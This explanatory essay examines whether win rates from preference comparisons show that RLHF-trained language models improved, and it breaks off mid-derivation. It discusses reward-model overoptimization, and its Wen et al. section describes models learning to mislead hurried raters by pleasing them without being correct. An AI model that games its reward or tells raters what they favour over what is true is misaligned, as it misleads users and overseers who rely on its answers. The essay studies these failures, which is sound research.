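# Judging preference-trained language models by preference comparisons: when the evidence is circular

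## Preference training and preference evaluation

Preference training adjusts a language model so that people, or other models standing in for people, choose its answers more often. A language model trained only on internet text continues whatever text it receives, so developers train it further to make it an assistant. At one stage of this training, they show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one each person picks, and adjust the model to produce answers of the kind people pick. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known through ChatGPT. Developers often evaluate the trained model in much the same way, by asking people or another language model to choose between its answers and a rival model's, then reporting how often the new model wins.

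Preference judgements are used both to train a model and to assess whether the training worked. If raters tend to favour long or confident answers whatever their merit, a model can do well in both training and evaluation by giving longer, more confident answers. This overlap is found across the field. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) lists reward modelling, policy optimization, win rates and the ranking of systems as uses of the same kind of data. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) studies public leaderboards and reward models together, since both turn pairwise judgements into scores.

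Preference training is only one part of how developers now build assistants. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, last revised September 2026), Lambert divides the later training into three kinds. Instruction tuning teaches the question-and-answer format. Preference tuning mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards covers tasks such as mathematics, where a program can mark the answer. The circularity discussed here concerns preference tuning, which developers use largely because no program can mark the qualities it shapes.

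### From comparisons to scores

In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert compares two answers about the capital of France. Answer A is "Paris." Answer B is "Paris – the capital since 987, home of the Eiffel Tower." The annotator in the example picks B. If the prompt was "What is the capital of France?", both answers name the right city. B also gives a date, which an annotator with many more pairs to get through will probably not look up.

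The language model being trained is called the policy because it acts as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Developers sample answers from the policy or its earlier versions and collect preference comparisons between them. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues gathered 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). For OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine answers per prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Some interfaces allow ties, and some ask how much better the winner is, but Lambert notes that in practice almost everyone reduces the result to a chosen and a rejected answer. The record of the Paris comparison then holds the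 prompt, the two answers and the fact that B won, but not the reason, which could be the date, the length or the friendlier tone.

The next step fits a reward model to these records. This is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score $r(x,y)$ of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

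$$P(B \text{ beats } A \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,B) - r(x,A)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. B's predicted chance of being chosen is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if B leads by one point, and 95% if it leads by three. Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, which is equivalent to minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. If 73 of 100 annotators pick B, a sufficiently flexible reward model ends up scoring B about one point above A. Adding ten points to every answer's score changes no prediction, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers.

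The formula is convenient, but it assumes that all answers to a prompt sit on one scale, so that if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A has to beat C about 78% of the time. Real raters' choices need not follow this pattern. The formula also hides disagreement between raters. The fitted gap between the two Paris answers is the same whether each of the 100 annotators wavers between them or 73 always want detail and 27 always want brevity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as a hidden assumption about whose preferences count, and adds that the reward model approximates human preferences rather than the true reward, which nobody observes. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* that evaluation leaderboards also force varied preferences into a single Bradley-Terry ranking.

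### Training the policy

With a reward model in hand, developers no longer need a person for each answer. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The standard objective, in the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

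where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before this stage. The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for moving away from the start. KL divergence takes the answers that the new policy gives and averages the logarithm of how much more probable each has become than it was at the start. It is zero when nothing has changed, and the coefficient β sets its price. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single type of answer, and it keeps answers close to those on which the reward model had its training. Far from that territory the scores are unreliable, and pushing too hard against them produces overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it should measure stalls or falls.

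The objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Suppose the starting policy answers A 75% of the time and B 25%, and B's reward is one point higher, which corresponds to a 73% majority among annotators. At β = 0.5 the ideal trained policy answers B 71% of the time, with a KL divergence of about 0.47. At β = 0.1 it answers B practically always. The same majority can therefore become near-certainty in the model's behaviour, depending on β, which the annotators never saw.

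Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges this solution to express an answer's score as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, plus a term that cancels in comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. Developers can then put that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the policy directly on chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

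### Win rate, and why training already raises it

A win rate is the average probability that a rater prefers the model's answer to an opponent's. The average runs over prompts, over the answers the model gives and over the answers the opponent gives:

$$\text{Win rate}(\pi, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \pi_0}\,\big[\,P(y \text{ beats } y_0 \mid x)\,\big]$$

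In practice, evaluators draw one answer from each side, ask which is better, and count the wins. The opponent $\pi_0$ may be an older model, a competing model or a set of human texts. Stiennon and colleagues used summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. If the opponent in the Paris example is the policy before preference training, and two identical answers count as half a win, the policy with β = 0.5 wins 61% of comparisons. The policy that always answers B wins 67%, the highest possible rate here, because the opponent also answers B a quarter of the time.

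The Bradley-Terry formula relates this number to the quantity that training raised. Under the formula, the log-odds that $y$ beats $y_0$ (the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of winning and losing) are exactly $r(x,y) - r(x,y_0)$. Averaged over prompts and answers, they equal the policy's mean score minus the opponent's mean score. Training cannot change the opponent's mean, so raising the policy's mean score raises the mean log-odds of winning by the same amount. The reward in RLHF is therefore a win rate on a log-odds scale. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) sets out this equivalence and proves that, if Bradley-Terry holds and there is no KL penalty, the policy with the highest mean score has the highest possible win rate against every opponent.

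In practice, preference training may not raise the win rate, either because new raters don't share the preferences that the reward model encodes or because the optimizer fails. Zhang and Ranganath trained a small open model, Pythia-2.8b, on two public dialogue datasets. For each dataset, they used one judge model both to label the training pairs and to score the final win rates, so the training signal and the evaluator agreed by design. Even then, models trained with the standard RLHF objective beat the starting model 55% to 70% of the time on one dataset and 58% to 67% on the other, depending on β. Some related objectives produced win rates well below 50%. How far the optimizer had reduced its loss predicted the win rate better than the choice of objective did. This link is weaker for DPO, since a better DPO loss does not guarantee a higher win rate. A win rate is therefore informative about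 whether optimization succeeded, but not about whether the objective was worth optimizing.

### Three rewards

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards. Target quality, R*, is what the developers want, such as a correct program or a true answer. Establishing it usually takes several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for training at scale. Human approval, R-human, is the judgment individual raters give in practice, with limited time and knowledge and the usual shortcuts. The training reward, R-train, is the automatic score derived from approval.

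R-train is the reward used in the reinforcement learning step. R-human is used both in the comparisons that train the reward model and in the raters' judgments of the finished model. R* affects the standard pipeline only indirectly, through the instructions developers write for raters and how carefully they choose those raters. For the Paris prompt, R-train is one point higher for B than for A, and R-human is the share of raters who chose B, 73%. R* depends on whether the date is correct and useful to the person asking.

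In the same work, Wen and colleagues measured all three on a programming task. R* was whether a program passed every unit test in a benchmark, which had an average of 34 tests per problem. R-human was the verdict of students who had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. The researchers had noticed that students tend to write a couple of easy tests, so for R-train they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This crude score correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63), while actual correctness correlated with them at only 0.49. The researchers had set out to imitate human approval, and by that standard R-train was a good reward, but it also reproduced the faults in that approval.

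Developers can narrow the gap between R-human and R*, and the better projects work hard to do so. Stiennon and colleagues report that in an earlier summarization project, labelers rated the summaries highly but researchers thought they were fairly poor. In response, they gave labelers detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. Labelers then agreed with researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, which is about as much agreement as one could ask for, since researchers agreed with each other on 73%. But bringing the labelers' approval close to the researchers' does not help where researchers would also miss a false date. Ouyang and colleagues, whose main measure was again how often labelers preferred the model to a baseline, acknowledge that their procedure aligns a model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers.

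### What preference data alone can measure

Zhang and Ranganath prove that, under two conditions, no statistic can get more out of preference comparisons than the win rate does. They consider any procedure that takes a model, an opponent, a set of prompts and the raters' preferences and returns a number, and they ask when that number is grounded in the preference data.

Preference-consistency covers the simplest case, in which there is one prompt, the model always gives one answer and its opponent always gives another. The model's score must rise whenever raters become more likely to prefer its answer. Without this condition, a model that always produced the rejected answer could get the highest score. Prevalence-consistency requires each case to count in proportion to how often it occurs. If a model answers B 71% of the time and A 29% of the time, its score must be 0.71 times the score of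 a model that always answers B plus 0.29 times the score of one that always answers A. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

The proof first uses prevalence-consistency to split any evaluation into single pairs of answers, weighted by how often each pair occurs. Preference-consistency then requires each pair to contribute $h(P)$, where $P$ is the probability that raters prefer the model's answer and $h$ is some increasing function. The total is the average of $h(P)$, which is a win rate, possibly on a transformed scale. It is the ordinary win rate if $h(P) = P$, and under Bradley-Terry it is the RLHF reward up to a constant if $h$ is the log-odds. Ranking accuracy, the share of stored pairs in which a model gives the preferred answer the higher score, does not satisfy both conditions because it counts pairs the model might hardly ever produce. *Pairwise Reference Alignment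 as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* studies a measure of this type and does not present it as a complete measure of human preference or alignment.

The second condition is more contestable than the first. Someone who cares about the worst-served group of users will not want to weight everyone by prevalence, and Khalaf and colleagues propose choosing models by their worst-case performance under plausible shifts in the preference data. Their proposal violates prevalence-consistency for a respectable reason, but the larger limit still applies because a worst-case win rate is also calculated from raters' preferences.

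Annotators do not check the date, so 73% of them pick B whether or not Paris became the capital of France in 987. The comparisons are the same in both cases, and so are the reward model, the trained policy and the 61% win rate, for any choice of $h$ and any opponent. Collecting more comparisons would make the 73% estimate more precise but would not show whether the date is right. Any check on whether preferences track R* must therefore use something outside the preference data, such as a reference work, a full set of unit tests or an expert with unlimited time. That something could also be an assumption, for instance that raters know enough about the subject to be right more often than not. This assumption is reasonable for the capital of France but much less so for the year Paris became the capital. In the earlier summarization project, the labelers' ratings did not reveal the problem; the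 researchers found it by reading the summaries themselves.

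## What a high win rate is evidence for

If annotators choose the same answers whether or not the date is right, it is tempting to conclude that a high win rate shows nothing about quality. The argument for that conclusion goes like this:

1. Training changes the policy so that raters prefer its answers more often.
2. The evaluation counts how often raters prefer the policy's answers.
3. So if training succeeds in raising approval, the win rate will be high whether or not the answers have improved in target quality.
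4. A result that is equally likely under two hypotheses gives no reason to favour either.
5. So a high win rate is no evidence that target quality improved.

Training aims to raise approval but can fail, as it did for some of the models that Zhang and Ranganath trained. Because a high win rate is not guaranteed, observing one provides some information.

Training and evaluation also don't need to use the same data. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training, so the comparisons were new, but the labelers' way of judging carried over from training. A labeler who never looks up dates when comparing answers for the training set probably won't do so for the test set either.

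The third step is true, since raters by definition prefer the answers of a policy that has raised their approval. But it doesn't establish how often approval rises without quality improving, which depends on which errors raters can notice. Almost every annotator would notice an answer that gave Lyon as the capital of France, but few would notice that a date was wrong by a century. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the students' approval was a flawed but far from useless guide to correctness.

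The fourth step is sound, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Even if a high win rate cannot separate better answers from merely more pleasing ones, it can still be evidence of better answers, because it makes it less likely that training produced neither. A numerical example makes it easier to see how much evidence it provides.

### Three hypotheses and one result

Suppose a developer has trained a policy and considers three hypotheses: training failed, so raters like the new answers no more than the old ones; training raised approval only; or training raised both target quality and approval. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that the chance of a high win rate is 0.05 if training failed, 0.90 if it raised approval only, and 0.95 if it raised both. The first figure is above zero because a sample of comparisons can be lucky, and the third is slightly higher than the second because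 raters may notice a real improvement.

By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after a result are the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the chances that each hypothesis gave the result. With $W$ for a high win rate, $Q$ for better quality and $A$ for approval only:

$$\frac{P(Q \mid W)}{P(A \mid W)} = \frac{P(W \mid Q)}{P(W \mid A)} \times \frac{P(Q)}{P(A)}$$

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio. If the three hypotheses start out equally probable, a high win rate changes their probabilities as follows:

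| Hypothesis | Chance of a high win rate | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training failed | 0.05 | 33% | 3% |
| Training raised approval only | 0.90 | 33% | 47% |
| Training raised target quality | 0.95 | 33% | 50% |

The win rate nearly rules out failure. It barely distinguishes between the other two hypotheses, with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06, which turns even odds into about 51 to 49. The win rate is still some evidence of better answers, since it raises the probability that quality improved from 33% to 50%. But nearly all of that increase comes from ruling out failure, so a developer who already knew that training had raised approval would learn almost nothing more about quality.

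The results of some checks depend more on quality than on approval. For example, an expert might look up the dates in a sample of answers and find fewer errors than before. Suppose this result has a chance of 0.9 if quality improved and 0.2 if only approval did. The likelihood ratio is then 4.5, and even odds become about 82 to 18. It would take 28 high win rates to move the odds that far, even if each were independent evidence. They would not be independent, because the same habits of judgement would affect them all.

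Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it was fine-tuned from, 85% of the time. InstructGPT also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. On tasks where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These last two results are more direct evidence than the 85% win rate of whether the answers had become better or only more agreeable.

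However, preference training made performance worse on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing some of the original kind of training back in restored much of the lost performance without lowering the labelers' preference scores. Anyone who saw only those scores would have had little sign of the decline or the recovery.

A high win rate can support much more confidence in better quality when the starting odds favor better quality over approval only. Suppose raters in a subject readily catch mistakes, so approval seldom rises without quality. Before seeing any results, a developer might assign probabilities of 50% to failure, 5% to approval only and 45% to better quality. A high win rate then raises the probability of better quality to 86%, but the odds of better quality against approval only barely move, from 9:1 to 9.5:1. Most of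 the developer's confidence that approval means quality comes from a prior belief about the raters, which the win rate does not test.

### When using evidence twice is a fault

Philosophers of science have long argued over whether evidence can support a theory built to fit it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), a theory predicts a consequence if it was constructed before anyone had verified that consequence, and accommodates it otherwise. Predictivists hold that evidence confirms a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it.

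*Theory-Confirmation and History* (Worrall, 2006) argues that whether evidence supports a theory depends on whether it was used to construct the theory, not on when it was discovered. Astronomers knew the details of Mercury's orbit long before general relativity, but those details still support the theory because Einstein did not need them to construct it. Worrall contrasts this with a creationist who believes that God made the world in 4004 BC and explains fossils by adding that God put bone-like objects in the rocks. This version of creationism entails the fossil record exactly, but the fossil record does not support it, because the creationist could have accommodated any other pattern in the same way.

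Worrall thinks it is too simple to conclude from such cases that data never support a theory that someone used them to construct. A nineteenth-century physicist who accepted the wave theory of light, but did not know the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp, could calculate it from the spacing of the bright bands behind a pair of slits. The measurement supports the resulting claim about the wavelength about as strongly as anything could, even though the physicist used it to derive that claim. It gives no similar support to the wave theory itself, which the physicist had to assume to do the calculation.

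The developer with the uneven odds is in the same position as the physicist. The developer makes a general assumption, that raters' preferences track quality in this subject, and a specific claim, that this policy's answers are better. A high win rate strongly supports the claim if the assumption is true, but it does not support the assumption itself.

Mayo (2014) argues in *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts* that data are good evidence for a hypothesis if they fit it and if so good a fit would have been very improbable had the hypothesis been false. She thinks this severity requirement, not novelty, is the real issue, and that reused data can meet it. After someone dented her 1976 Camaro, she searched near the scene for a car whose tail fin matched the dent, and police officers had the driver back into her car. The fit was perfect, and there were silver paint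 chips on the fin. Although she had used the dent to find the suspect, it was still good evidence against him, because an innocent driver's car would have been very unlikely to match so well.

Mayo objects to rules of inference that would have made the data fit the hypothesis whether or not it was true. Immanuel Velikovsky, for example, believed that cosmic catastrophes caused events described in ancient texts. When a culture's records didn't mention these catastrophes, he proposed that the culture had suffered collective amnesia. Missing records therefore couldn't count against his theory, whether or not anyone had forgotten anything.

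Mayo also holds that new data do not always provide a severe test, and win rates are an example. InstructGPT was tested on new prompts and comparisons, so the test did not break a rule against reusing data. Whether such a test is severe depends on the hypothesis. It is severe for the claim that training raised approval, because in the example a high win rate has a chance of only 0.05 if that claim is false. It is not severe for the claim that training raised target quality, because that claim is also false if only approval rose, and a high win rate then has a chance of 0.90. Mayo insists that a severe test must account for all the ways a hypothesis could be false, so ruling out failed training is not enough.

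A win rate can be a sound measurement of approval even though developers designed the training to raise it. The reasoning follows Mayo (2008), *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, which responds to a related objection to severity from Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober. Someone who weighs an object on a reliable scale will always find some hypothesis about its weight that fits the reading, so it might seem that no weighing can be severe. Mayo replies that the scale would rarely have given this particular weight if that weight were wrong.

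However, reuse can seriously weaken the claim about approval. Mayo describes a researcher who keeps collecting data until a chosen value falls outside the confidence interval, which is bound to happen eventually even if the value is correct. Developers do something similar if they save many versions of a model during training, calculate a win rate for each and report the highest. Zhang and Ranganath recommend using win rates to choose among saved versions for DPO and related methods, which is a sensible way to choose. But if training had failed and each of 20 versions still had an independent 5% chance of a high win rate, there would be a 64% chance that at least one version had a high win rate. Versions from one training run resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower. The developer should still measure the chosen version again on fresh comparisons.

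Climate scientists often set an uncertain quantity in a model, such as the cooling effect of airborne particles, to the value that best matches past temperatures, and many of them hold that the same temperatures cannot then support the model. Steele and Werndl disagree, and in *Model-Selection Theory* they call the rule against using the same data twice "too crude". Their 2013 paper, *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, compares two families of models by the probability that each gives to the data, averaged over the settings that the family allows. Scientists can then use the same data to find the best settings and to judge which family fits better overall. The paper cites a 2002 study by Harvey and Kaufmann, in which temperature records narrowed the plausible range for the cooling effect and also favoured models that combined natural and human influences over models with human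 influences alone.

Even on this more permissive view, approval is not enough to infer quality. Steele and Werndl distinguish confidence in a hypothesis relative to one rival from confidence in it relative to all its alternatives. In the example with three equally probable hypotheses, a high win rate doubles the odds of better quality against the other two combined, from 1:2 to 1:1, but barely changes the odds against the approval-only hypothesis. If two hypotheses give the data exactly the same probability, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the data don't support one over the other. Steele and Werndl give the example of a climate whose future does not depend on its past. Past temperatures could not help anyone choose between forecasts for that climate, even if some were set aside for testing. Collecting new preference comparisons doesn't help either if the new raters overlook the same errors.

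Steele and Werndl object to counting one piece of evidence twice. In their example, a detective names a rich lady as the most likely murderer because of an expensive earring and some hair at the scene, and cannot then cite the earring and the hair as further evidence against her. A developer makes much the same mistake by treating a rising reward-model score and a high win rate from the same labelers as two independent signs of quality.

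Separate data do help with a different problem, overfitting, in which a model suits only the accidents of one sample. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science*, argue that cross-validation, which fits a model to some of the data and tests it on the rest, supports part of the intuition against double use. Cross-validation would catch a reward model that had memorized its training comparisons, but not one that had correctly learned the annotators' fondness for unchecked dates, because the same fondness would appear in the comparisons set aside for testing.

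Psychologists face a similar problem when two tests agree. In a 1959 article on test validation, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske treated each score as a product of both the trait and the method used to measure it. Two questionnaires about sociability may agree because both capture sociability, or because the same person gives flattering answers to both. Campbell and Fiske took agreement between similar methods as evidence of reliability, and agreement between very different methods as evidence of validity. They recommended measuring several traits by several methods. If scores for different traits agree whenever the method is the same, the method is probably responsible for some of the agreement. A developer could similarly ask raters to score accuracy and friendliness separately, and have someone else check the facts. If the accuracy scores follow the friendliness scores more closely than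 the facts, the raters are not really measuring accuracy.

Of these positions, only the strict ban on double use rejects reuse in itself. Worrall defends the idea behind the ban but softens it. Mayo objects to tests that would probably have come out the same way even if the hypothesis were false. Steele and Werndl object to counting evidence twice and give no credit to evidence that was equally likely under both hypotheses. Campbell and Fiske discount agreement that a shared method could have produced. None of these last three positions would rule out a win rate on fresh comparisons as evidence of approval, but all of them give reasons to doubt that it separates quality from approval.

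### If preference is the target

The argument so far assumes that target quality is something other than what raters prefer, but one can reject that assumption. If aligning a model simply means giving people what they prefer, then raters' choices are direct observations of the target. Training a model to be preferred and then counting how often raters prefer it is then no more suspicious than teaching people to drive and then giving them a driving test.

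Zhang and Ranganath's proof formalizes this objection by showing that the only evaluations grounded in preference data alone are forms of win rate. The objection is also persuasive in matters of taste. One of Ouyang and colleagues' example prompts is a request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach and makes friends with a seal. If the person who asked for the story prefers one version, it is hard to see what other standard would make that version worse. About 46% of the prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model data were requests to generate text and another 11% were requests for brainstorming, while questions made up about 15%. Some of the generated texts will have contained factual claims that a reader could misjudge, but for a large share of requests, preference may be about the best measure of quality available.

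A person's preference can mean several things. A stated preference is the choice someone makes when asked, an informed preference is the choice they would make if they knew the relevant facts, and a considered preference is the one they would hold after reflection, including on how the choice affects other people. For the Paris prompt, 73 of 100 annotators state a preference for B. If the date is wrong and someone tells them so, many would presumably switch to A. On reflection, some might also decide that a short answer serves people better than trivia they did not ask for. The win rate measures only stated preferences, so even someone who defines alignment as satisfying preferences needs a reason to think that informed and considered preferences match them.

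Zhang and Ranganath's proof does not help decide how much raters should know before their preferences count. In their framework, the developer chooses the prompts and the opponent directly, while the raters' preference probabilities depend on the environment in which the developer collects the comparisons. Giving raters ten minutes to judge a program creates a different environment from giving them an afternoon and a full set of tests. The two environments may produce different win rates, but the proof applies equally to both.

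In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject preferences as the target of alignment. They argue that annotators' choices in RLHF usually don't express their own preferences. When a developer asks which answer follows the instructions better, the annotator judges each answer as an example of its kind, much as a judge at a dog show can pick the best spaniel without wanting to own one. These "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements, as the paper calls them, are evidence of whether an answer meets a standard such as helpfulness or truthfulness, and the annotator can be mistaken about that.

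They also describe cases in which different kinds of preference diverge. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories. Adding up their answers is reasonable for measuring immediate enjoyment, but not for reaching an overall judgement that considers the law and writers' interests. Or most annotators might be insensitive to antisemitic tropes, so a model trained on their majority view of what is harmful causes harm. People's preferences also change, sometimes because of the products they use, and a system that optimizes for current preferences may end up manipulating them.

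Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that aiming at informed preferences solves part of this problem. It does not settle what an assistant should do when someone's values change and the new values are no better informed than the old. They propose aligning a general assistant with the standard of a good assistant, which the people it affects would have to negotiate. They still see a use for reward models in narrow tasks such as mathematics homework, where they think people can usually weigh correctness against length and a single score can represent the result. The score still has to reflect actual correctness, which is what hurried raters judge least reliably.

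Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that they offer no decisive argument for any one thesis. A defender of preferences can reply that people will accept a negotiated standard because they prefer it to the alternatives, and that somebody will still have to judge whether an answer meets it. This is a good reply to anyone who hopes for a standard independent of human judgement, and it means that every check on raters will itself need checking. But it does not justify relying on the win rate, because preferring a standard after discussion is quite different from preferring answer B after a few minutes' reading.

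How directly a win rate measures success depends on the target, as InstructGPT shows. Ouyang and colleagues distinguish the stated preferences to which they aligned the model from any broader notion of "human values". They also say that they want it to act on users' intentions, including implicit ones such as staying truthful. The 85% win rate comes close to directly measuring success at satisfying their labelers' stated preferences, but it is only indirect evidence that the model helps users truthfully, so that target required the separate measurements of truthfulness.

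### Four degrees of overlap

When preference is only a proxy for quality, an evaluation is weaker evidence of quality the more its evaluator shares with the training signal. If developers score the policy with the same reward model that trained it, the overlap is complete, and a higher score shows only that the optimizer worked. Suppose the reward model gives extra credit to any answer that contains a year. The policy learns to add years and receives the same extra credit in the evaluation. People may not like the added years, so the higher score does not even establish that human approval rose.

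Developers can instead use another reward model fitted to similar comparisons. Two models fitted from different starting points, or to different samples of the same annotators' choices, will not have all the same quirks. If only one of them scores answers too highly for mentioning years, comparing their scores can reveal the problem. But both will learn whatever the annotators consistently preferred, including confident dates that nobody checked.

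With new raters of the same kind, the evaluation tests human approval. If the reward model overvalued the mention of years and people do not care for it, the win rate will fall. Ouyang and colleagues found in a preliminary experiment that labelers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers did. This is evidence that the model had not simply learned the tastes of a few individuals. It is much weaker evidence about errors that both groups would miss, because new raters with the same few minutes and no reference work will miss the same false dates.

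A different kind of evaluator can also have the same weaknesses as the annotators. Judge models and members of the public voting on a website may have had no part in the training comparisons, but if they favour longer and more confident answers, they will choose B for the same reason the annotators did. A different kind of evaluator is useful to the extent that its errors differ from the annotators' errors on answers of the same true quality. A judge model that shares the annotators' preference for detail may therefore add less evidence than one more annotator who looks up the date.

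## Scoring a model with the reward model that trained it

A developer who has just trained a policy can evaluate it with little extra work, because the reward model can score any answer to any prompt. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work that evaluated answers this way, and argue that researchers should not judge answers with the reward model they optimized. Such a score overstates the gain in quality by an amount that depends on how closely the evaluator's errors match those in the training signal. A small statistical model makes this relationship exact.

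### A model of shared error

Let $U$ be the target quality of an answer. The reward model cannot observe $U$, so it gives the answer a training score $P = U + E$, where $E$ is its error on that answer. A separate evaluator gives a score $V = U + F$, where $F$ is its own error. If the reward model and the evaluator both overrate answers that mention a year, $E$ and $F$ are both positive for answer B to the Paris prompt.

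Suppose that, across the starting policy's answers, quality and the two errors are normally distributed with mean zero, quality is independent of both errors, and the errors have correlation $r$. An evaluator whose errors are unrelated to those of the training reward model has $r = 0$. If the training reward model is also the evaluator, then $F = E$ and so $r = 1$.

Training favours answers with a high $P$. For normal variables, the expected value of any one of them given $P$ is a straight line, whose slope is its covariance with $P$ divided by the variance of $P$. The covariance of $U$ with $P$ is just the variance of $U$, since the error is independent of quality. The covariance of $V$ with $P$ also includes the covariance of the two errors. This gives

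$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid P=p] = \frac{\sigma_U^2}{\sigma_U^2+\sigma_E^2}\,p, \qquad \mathbb{E}[V \mid P=p] = \frac{\sigma_U^2 + r\,\sigma_E\,\sigma_F}{\sigma_U^2+\sigma_E^2}\,p$$

where each σ is a standard deviation. If all three variances are 1, the slopes are 1/2 for quality and $(1+r)/2$ for the evaluator's score.

| Correlation of errors, r | Gain in quality per point of P | Gain in evaluator's score per point of P | Share of the measured gain that is not real |
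|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 44% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |

Because the lines are straight, the same ratios apply to average gains under any method that selects answers by $P$ alone. If a developer samples 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest training score, $P$ rises by about 2.5 on average and quality by 1.25. An evaluator with independent errors would report a gain of 1.25, and one whose errors have $r = 0.8$ would report 2.25. The exact solution to the RLHF objective also selects by $P$, because it multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{P/\beta}$. This shifts the mean of $P$ by $\sigma_P\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, so in this model both score and quality rise in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

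The evaluator's accuracy matters as well as the correlation, because only the product $r\,\sigma_E\,\sigma_F$ enters the formula. With $r = 0.8$ but evaluator errors half as large, the evaluator's score rises by 0.7 instead of 0.9, and the share of the rise that isn't real falls from 44% to 29%. An accurate evaluator can therefore be useful even if its remaining errors are still highly correlated with those of the reward model used in training.

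The assumption that errors are independent of quality is doubtful. Raters may overrate confident answers, and in some subjects confident answers may more often be wrong, in which case error rises as quality falls. If errors have twice the standard deviation of quality and a correlation of −0.75 with it, each point gained in $P$ lowers quality by a quarter of a point from the start. The statistical model also assumes normal distributions, which make extreme errors no more common, relative to ordinary ones, than extreme quality is. A reward model with rare but enormous errors would not fit that assumption. Finally, the statistical model describes errors on answers that the starting policy gives, but training can move the policy to answers that it almost never gave before.

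### When the score rises and quality falls

Testing real reward models against this picture requires knowing the quality of thousands of answers at many stages of optimization, and human labels for all of them would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a large reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from the InstructGPT project, as the true quality. They used this gold judge to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and kept 10% of the pairs for validation. They then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. The proxies stood in for the reward model of an ordinary project, and the gold judge stood in for the people whose preferences it imitates.

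The researchers optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy in two ways. They used reinforcement learning, which changes the policy, and best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ answers to each prompt from the unchanged policy and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. For both, they recorded how the gold score changed with $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers and 10 for the best of 60,000.

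In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell. Two formulas describe $R$, the gain in gold score over the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Gao and colleagues fitted the constants α and β separately for the two methods. (This β is unrelated to the coefficient on the KL penalty in the training objective.) The first term is the gain that would continue indefinitely if there were no losses, and β measures how quickly the losses accumulate. The logarithmic curve has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so they doubt that it holds for very small changes to the policy.

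Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, and for reinforcement learning it is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, so

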